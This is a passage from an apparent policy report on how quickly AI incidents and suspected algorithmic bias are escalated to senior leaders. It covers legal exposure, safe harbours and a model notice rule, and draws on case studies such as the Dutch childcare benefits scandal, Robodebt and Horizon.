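Misdiagnosing the cause can also put a harmful product back into use. In the Google Home incident, a developer stopped the faulty release when it had reached a quarter of users. The team restarted it after a colleague linked the excess traffic to a known bug, which turned out to cause only some of it. These engineers had investigated before they acted and were still wrong, so investigating first doesn't reliably protect leaders from bad information either.

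Labelling each point as observed, suspected or unknown can make the uncertainty clear. In the medication example, a notice at 13:00 could report as observed that an engineer had reproduced a reply recommending a dangerous change of dose. It could give the morning's update as the suspected cause, since complaints began two hours after it. It would list as unknown how many people were affected and whether the fault existed before the update. It would also give the time of the next notice.

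But readers tend to remember a suspicion and forget that it was labeled as one. The summary that reached the managers of the Columbia mission left out most of the engineers' doubts. Each update should therefore record whether engineers have confirmed each earlier suspicion, dropped it or left it open. Leaders also have to be willing to correct their public statements, which Cruise's leaders were not.

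Shutting a system down on weak evidence is far more disruptive than sending a message, so it should require stronger evidence. The next table compares stopping only the conversations about medication with stopping the whole assistant. It assumes that the fault affects only medication conversations, which make up 1 in 100, and that at 11:30 there is a 20 per cent chance that the complaints are real.

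| What the company stops | Harmless replies lost per dangerous reply prevented, on average, at 11:30 | The same at 13:00, once an engineer has reproduced the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Medication conversations | 99 | 19 |
| The whole assistant | About 10,000 | About 2,000 |

At 11:30, losing 99 ordinary answers about medicines to prevent one dangerous answer may well be worthwhile if the interruption lasts only until the engineer has finished checking, but losing 10,000 answers of all kinds is much harder to defend. Leaders who hear early should therefore look for the smallest interruption that would contain the harm, and set a time to review it. Early notice is worth less if the company can't stop one kind of conversation without stopping others, because its leaders then have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing.

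### What an early record can prove

Notifying executives establishes a date by which they knew about a danger. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may show what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. This helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but it also helps a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew and when.

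Leaders can have a financial reason to avoid being told. In California, a court can award punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the wrongdoing, for example by consciously disregarding people's safety. A company may therefore pay less in damages if a warning stops with a junior engineer than if it reaches a vice president who ignores it.

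Still, delaying notice removes less of the risk than it seems to. In the medication example, the complaints from 11:00 and the engineer's test results from 13:00 exist whether or not anyone writes to an executive, and a court can usually order the company to produce them. The notice adds proof that leaders knew, which is most damaging if they then did nothing. If they blocked the medication conversations at 13:30, the notice becomes good evidence that the company took care. Keeping news from leaders or regulators can bring its own penalties, as it did for General Motors and First American.

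False alarms are the harder problem. Leaders who get 23 notices a month will rightly set most of them aside, but eventually they will set aside a real one. A lawyer will then show a jury that one notice and not the other 22. A short written reason for each decision helps because it records what the leader knew at the time, though it won't always persuade a jury that has seen the injury.

Companies often try to reduce this exposure by sending sensitive messages through lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege normally prevents a court from forcing a company to reveal confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects the communication, not the facts in it. An engineer who told a lawyer about a dangerous reply can still be asked in court whether the reply occurred.

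Privilege is also a poor fit for a notice whose main purpose is to help executives decide what to do with a product. Copying in a lawyer doesn't turn the notice into a request for legal advice. A related protection for documents prepared because of expected litigation is also limited. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, even though lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

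Sending every notice through the legal department would also cause delays. Dipple-Johnstone complained about callers who reported a breach affecting many customers but said that the company's general counsel hadn't authorised them to say more. It would be better to send questions about liability to a lawyer in a separate document. The notice itself would contain observations, suspicions labelled as such and requests for decisions, in language the company would accept having read out in court. Engineers should leave out words like "negligent", which express a legal conclusion they aren't qualified to reach.

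A government could reduce the exposure further with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. The legal protection GovAI wants to pilot is one example. The idea has become more urgent since October 2026, when the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the task force has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

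Weaker protections already exist elsewhere, such as the American rule that reporting a problem with a drug isn't an admission that the drug caused harm. The British data protection regulator has said it considers a company's cooperation when setting penalties. Neither protects a company from having to compensate the people it injured, and an AI safe harbour probably shouldn't either, since victims would then lose compensation because the company reported the incident.

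A safe harbour would help with executive notice only if it covered the internal notices behind the report to the government, at least by preventing a regulator from using them as an admission of fault. If it protected only the report, staff might write that frankly and keep their internal messages too vague for leaders to act on. Victims could still use the underlying logs and complaints. The protection should lapse if the company concealed the danger or failed to act on it.

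A safe harbour could also make over-reporting worse. Fear of liability seems to have led drug sponsors to report too much rather than too little. If the law protected only companies that reported, a cautious lawyer would advise reporting everything. This risk is a good reason to begin with a pilot, which should also protect reasonable, documented decisions not to report and count useless reports as well as candid ones.

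### A model rule

Some organisations have written rules for early notice. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, a state data office's guide for Virginia's public agencies, tells staff to report a suspected AI incident immediately to the person responsible for the system. Within an hour, that person should preserve the evidence, grade the incident, notify managers and, if possible, stop a system that is causing material harm. For critical incidents, the template suggests considering hourly updates to management. The agency has five business days to finish investigating, so managers hear about the incident well before the cause is certain.

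The template has some gaps that a company should avoid. It names no deputy for the system's owner, so a notice could wait until the owner returned from holiday. Its severity levels are also open to dispute. In one example, a fraud detector flags and delays 50 legitimate applications for benefits. The template rates this as level 2, although its definition of level 1 includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect benefits. The rating matters because only level 1 requires the owner to notify the agency's lawyers immediately.

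The following rule is an illustration for a company like the one in the medication example. Its time limits are guesses that a real company would have to adjust.

1. The clock starts when anyone reports a specific reply or action that could seriously injure someone or that breaks one of the company's written safety limits. The reporter needn't know the cause or think that harm is likely.
2. The on-call engineer has two hours from that report to rule it out. A notice goes out as soon as the engineer confirms the problem, or when the two hours end without an answer. If someone could die in the meantime, it goes out at once.
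3. The engineer may block the affected kind of conversation at any time without asking permission.
4. The notice goes by phone and in writing to a duty executive named on a weekly rota. If the executive doesn't acknowledge it within 15 minutes, it goes to a named deputy.
5. The first message fits on one screen. It lists what staff have observed, suspect and don't know, what they have already done, and which decisions they need. Sending it stops the deletion of relevant logs.
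6. Within 30 minutes the duty executive grants or refuses each request, records the reason, and decides who else must know. The executive doesn't direct the engineers.
7. Updates follow every hour until the harm stops, and then daily until engineers know the cause. Corrections go immediately to everyone who received the original, and to anyone who speaks for the company.
8. If staff disagree about severity, they use the higher level until the incident is over.
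9. The incident commander can downgrade or withdraw a notice by giving a reason. The original stays on file, and nobody suffers for a false alarm raised in good faith.
10. Every quarter, someone outside the product team counts the missed, late and needless notices and proposes changes to the trigger.

In the medication example, the clock would start at 11:00 with the first complaint. At 13:00 the engineer would reproduce the fault, block the medication conversations and call the duty executive. By 13:30 the executive would have decided whether to warn the people who had received the 167 dangerous replies, two days before anyone knew the cause. If the complaints had been mistaken and the engineer had shown this by 13:00, no executive would have heard about them.

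The quarterly check is likely to be biased against early notice, because needless notices are easier to count than missed ones. With the sensitive trigger and two hours of triage, the company would send about 25 notices a quarter, 15 of them needless. It would also dismiss about 575 events, of which only one or two were serious. A reviewer who reopened 50 of those at random would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious one. The reviewer would do better to start from injuries, lawsuits and news stories that came to light later, and check whether anyone had reported the problem and, if so, why senior leaders weren't told.

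## Can systematic bias be escalated within hours?

Under the model rule, the time limit starts when someone reports a specific reply or action, but systematic bias shows up only across many decisions. If a lender's AI tool favours one group, somebody has to compare approval rates before there is anything to tell senior leaders.

A notify-first rule that allowed no analysis would therefore miss most systematic bias. But a company whose tool makes many decisions can find a large gap with an hour or two of analysis, although establishing whether the gap is unlawful takes longer.

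### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

Suppose the tool approves 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 48 per cent from group B, and 1 applicant in 10 belongs to B. Over a few dozen decisions, a gap of that size could easily be luck. A standard formula gives the number of decisions on group B that a check needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b(1 − b) + a(1 − a) ÷ 9] ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two approval rates, 0.60 and 0.48. The 9 is the number of decisions on A for every one on B. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, which is how often the check would report a gap if the tool approved both groups at the same rate. The 0.84 sets the check's power, its chance of finding a real gap, at 80 per cent.

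A lender needs about 151 decisions on group B. One that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes 100 of them on group B, so it needs a day and a half to reach that number. One that makes 100,000 a day, with the same share on group B, needs about 22 minutes.

Small gaps take far longer to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. If the tool approved 57 per cent of group B, the check would need about 2,370 decisions on B, which would take 24 days at the lower volume and 6 hours at the higher. A small gap can also harm more people before anyone can detect it. With the 3-point gap, the tool would have approved about 71 fewer people in group B after 2,370 decisions than it would have at A's rate, compared with about 18 fewer after 151 decisions with the 12-point gap.

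A company that checks constantly will also flag gaps that are due to chance. If it tests 50 groups every hour at the 5 per cent level, it runs 1,200 tests a day and gets about 60 false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 1,200, which reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days. In the formula, 1.96 becomes about 4.10, so each test needs roughly three times as much data.

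| Approval rates, A and B | Type of check | Decisions on B needed | Time at 1,000 decisions a day | Time at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | One test | 151 | 1.5 days | 22 minutes |
| 60% and 48% | 50 groups every hour, corrected | About 470 | 4.7 days | 67 minutes |
| 60% and 57% | One test | About 2,370 | 24 days | 6 hours |
| 60% and 57% | 50 groups every hour, corrected | About 7,370 | 74 days | 18 hours |

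Statistical methods designed for data that arrive continuously would shorten the corrected times somewhat. The smaller lender would also do better to test less often, since it makes only about four decisions an hour on group B. Both lenders need to know who belongs to which group, but many companies don't record ethnicity or religion. Estimating these from names or addresses adds errors that the formula doesn't include.

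### A gap is not yet discrimination

Suppose the tool approves 70 per cent of applications for small loans and 40 per cent of those for large ones, regardless of the applicant's group. If two-thirds of A's applications are for small loans but only 27 per cent of B's are, the tool will approve 60 per cent of A's applications and 48 per cent of B's. Loan size explains the whole gap. An analyst could find this in an afternoon, but someone would still have to judge whether loan size is a good enough reason to refuse people. In many countries, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without adequate justification.

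Rules of thumb still require judgement. American hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of unfair impact. A hiring tool with approval rates of 60 and 48 per cent would just pass, because 48 is exactly four-fifths of 60. One that approved 57 per cent of group B would pass easily, but at 100,000 decisions a day it would reject 300 more people in that group daily than if it approved them at 60 per cent.

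An investigator can sometimes find discrimination by looking at the information a model uses, without measuring a gap between groups. The Dutch data protection regulator did this with the childcare benefits system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of their childcare costs. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

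From 2013 the office's benefits division used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications, then gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score. The highest-scoring applications went to an employee, who could hold up payment but couldn't see why the model had chosen them.

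In April 2017 someone tipped off the regulator that the division might be using nationality to decide whom to check. The tax office denied it that July. The division dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, but its director corrected the denial only in April 2019. In July 2020 the regulator concluded that this use of nationality had been discriminatory because it had no objective justification. It later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

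NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Tax Authority still held records of a second nationality for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The regulator found that keeping those records was unlawful, but also that the risk model didn't use them and counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch.

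Another warning from inside the division concerned a fraud investigation into a childminding agency and its customers, rather than the risk model. On 10 March 2017 Sandra Palmen, who coordinated the division's professional standards, wrote a memo advising managers to accept the parents' complaints and compensate them. The country's highest administrative court had ruled in favour of one of the parents two days earlier. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) shows that the division's management team discussed the memo on 14 March, so it reached them within four days.

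The managers set up one group to improve procedures, which finished in June 2018, and another to negotiate with the parents' lawyer. The talks failed, largely because the division wanted proof from the parents before it would pay. PwC found no evidence that the memo left the division before June 2019. The memo had no date, author or addressee, and nobody filed it with the management team's papers, which made it hard to find later.

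More senior people soon had much of the same information from elsewhere. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017. NL Times (2020) reported a parliamentary committee's finding that Eric Wiebes, then the minister responsible for the tax office, was "personally aware" of the disproportionate consequences for parents from that month. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the committee's chair, van Dam (2020), said ministers and top officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm.

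The ministry acted quickly only after an official had examined the investigation's files in detail and judged the investigation unsound. Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, heard this on 4 June 2019. The ministry formed a crisis team the same day and wrote to parliament within a week. This gives some support to investigating first, since a detailed review led to action when the earlier warnings had not. But Snel was also under growing pressure from parliament and the press, and the court had ruled against the tax office again in April.

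### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake about people whose income varied, rather than singling out a group such as foreigners. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to disprove the difference or repay the benefits.

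Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the second half. The scheme would count A$1,000 of undeclared pay in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who worked through one such case could see the error, but would need many cases to see how common it was. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

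Officials raised concerns before the robodebt scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that in 2014 Tenille Collins and Jason Ryman, who worked for the department developing the scheme, had reservations about proposing it without consulting legal and policy experts. That November a second department received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Law Society Journal adds that in January 2015 a minister, Marise Payne, received a brief that identified a possible need to change the law. At least one senior politician therefore had a written warning before the scheme sent any demands.

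The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the second department while the proposal was being prepared.

In January 2017, after public criticism, the Australian government paused the robodebt scheme to improve how it worked for recipients. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. But according to the anti-corruption commission, a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigators. A royal commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office for not seeking outside legal advice, and said the office's report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT*).

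In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the averaging was unlawful. According to The Canberra Times, a branch manager, Allyson Essex, testified that she told a deputy secretary about the advice, but the department didn't act. The royal commission was alarmed by a habit of leaving legal advice in draft and not ensuring senior officials saw it, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, found fault with the averaging in September 2019, almost five years after the first legal advice.

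A deadline for telling leaders could have brought the draft advice to more of them if it had covered drafts, but a colleague's false account could still have misled them. Staff should therefore attach the original advice or analysis to a notice, so that leaders don't depend on someone's summary.

### Horizon

Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI, that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. Self-employed subpostmasters used it in their branches. Its errors made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction.

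The subpostmasters themselves reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. Each report on its own could look like one person's carelessness or theft. The Post Office has since admitted that it did not listen to them.

The first volume of the public inquiry's report found that several senior people at the Post Office knew that the original version of the Horizon software, used until 2010, could be wrong. Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the organisation nevertheless kept up the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

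The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who learned what and when. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes. Until they appear, it is hard to judge how much earlier the Post Office's leaders could have acted. But a company can reduce the risk of such a failure by counting similar complaints together before blaming the people who made them.

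### Suspected or confirmed bias?

A company could tell leaders when a statistical test first raises an alert, when analysts have checked the gap, or when lawyers have confirmed that it is discrimination. Reporting every raw alert would produce too many false alarms, and waiting for legal confirmation takes too long. The Dutch regulator needed more than three years from the first tip, partly because the tax office had misinformed it.

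The best trigger is therefore suspected bias that somebody has briefly checked. Analysts would rule out faulty data, compare similar applications, and notify leaders if a gap remained or if they couldn't explain it within a fixed time, perhaps one working day. At the smaller lender, group B loses about 12 approvals a day with a 12-point gap. A day of checking is a modest delay, but three months of legal review would add about 1,100 lost approvals if the tool carried on unchanged.

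Some warnings don't depend on statistics and could reach leaders within hours. If an engineer finds that a model scores people by nationality, or a lawyer drafts advice that a scheme is unlawful, the company shouldn't wait for more decisions to accumulate before telling them.

A fair argument for waiting is that an accusation of discrimination is serious and a hasty correction may treat another group unfairly. Careful wording addresses much of this concern. The notice can state that the tool approves 60 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of another, and that nobody yet knows why. Leaders can then choose measures that are easy to reverse.

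Senior leaders could let the tool keep approving people but hold its refusals until someone has checked them. This works well when waiting does little harm, as when a government pauses demands for old debts, but less well when a family will lose a house if the loan doesn't arrive by Friday.

The smaller lender's tool refuses 412 people a day, so checking each refusal by hand for 15 minutes would occupy about 13 full-time employees. The larger lender would need almost 1,300. Companies that make the most decisions can detect bias fastest, but they are the least able to replace the tool with people. The larger lender would probably have to restore an earlier model or review only the borderline refusals. Reviewing only group B's refusals would take much less work, but it means treating the groups differently, so a lawyer should approve it first. Reviewers also need to see the reasons for a refusal,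 which the Dutch employees could not see.

A leader can order staff to keep records even when the suspicion is weak. An employee at the Dutch tax office deleted searches of applicants' nationalities, citing data protection law, so the regulator couldn't establish how often the division had run them. The division hadn't documented the model's early training either. The tax office said the model had used nationality since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016.

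Poor records can also make it harder to work out later whom to compensate. The Dutch government has paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. A newspaper's unnamed sources said that at least 20,000 of them were not victims and that senior officials ignored warnings about this (reported in NL Times, 2026).

### Laws that require notice of discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies 90 days to report algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general. For a company using a tool, the 90 days would have started when it discovered that the tool had caused discrimination, while for the tool's developer, it would have been enough that testing showed this was reasonably likely.

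The 2024 act never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. In May the state replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which drops both the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the duty to report it to the attorney general, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Discrimination can still be illegal under other laws.

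The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. If a tool materially influences a decision against someone, the company must explain the tool's role to that person within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* lists record-keeping, human review and reconsideration among the other duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

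Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and said enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He also expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law.

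Other AI laws do little to fill the gap, because the EU's reporting duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027 and New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for reporting to cover companies that deploy AI as well as those that build it. They also warn that disclosures will be unreliable until someone sets standards for reporting incidents.

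Colorado's notices to individuals each cover only one decision, so the people who receive them can't see a pattern. But the company will see every request for reconsideration. If its reviewers overturn refusals much more often for one group than for another, it has a reason to suspect bias and tell its leaders, even though the state no longer requires it to report what it finds.
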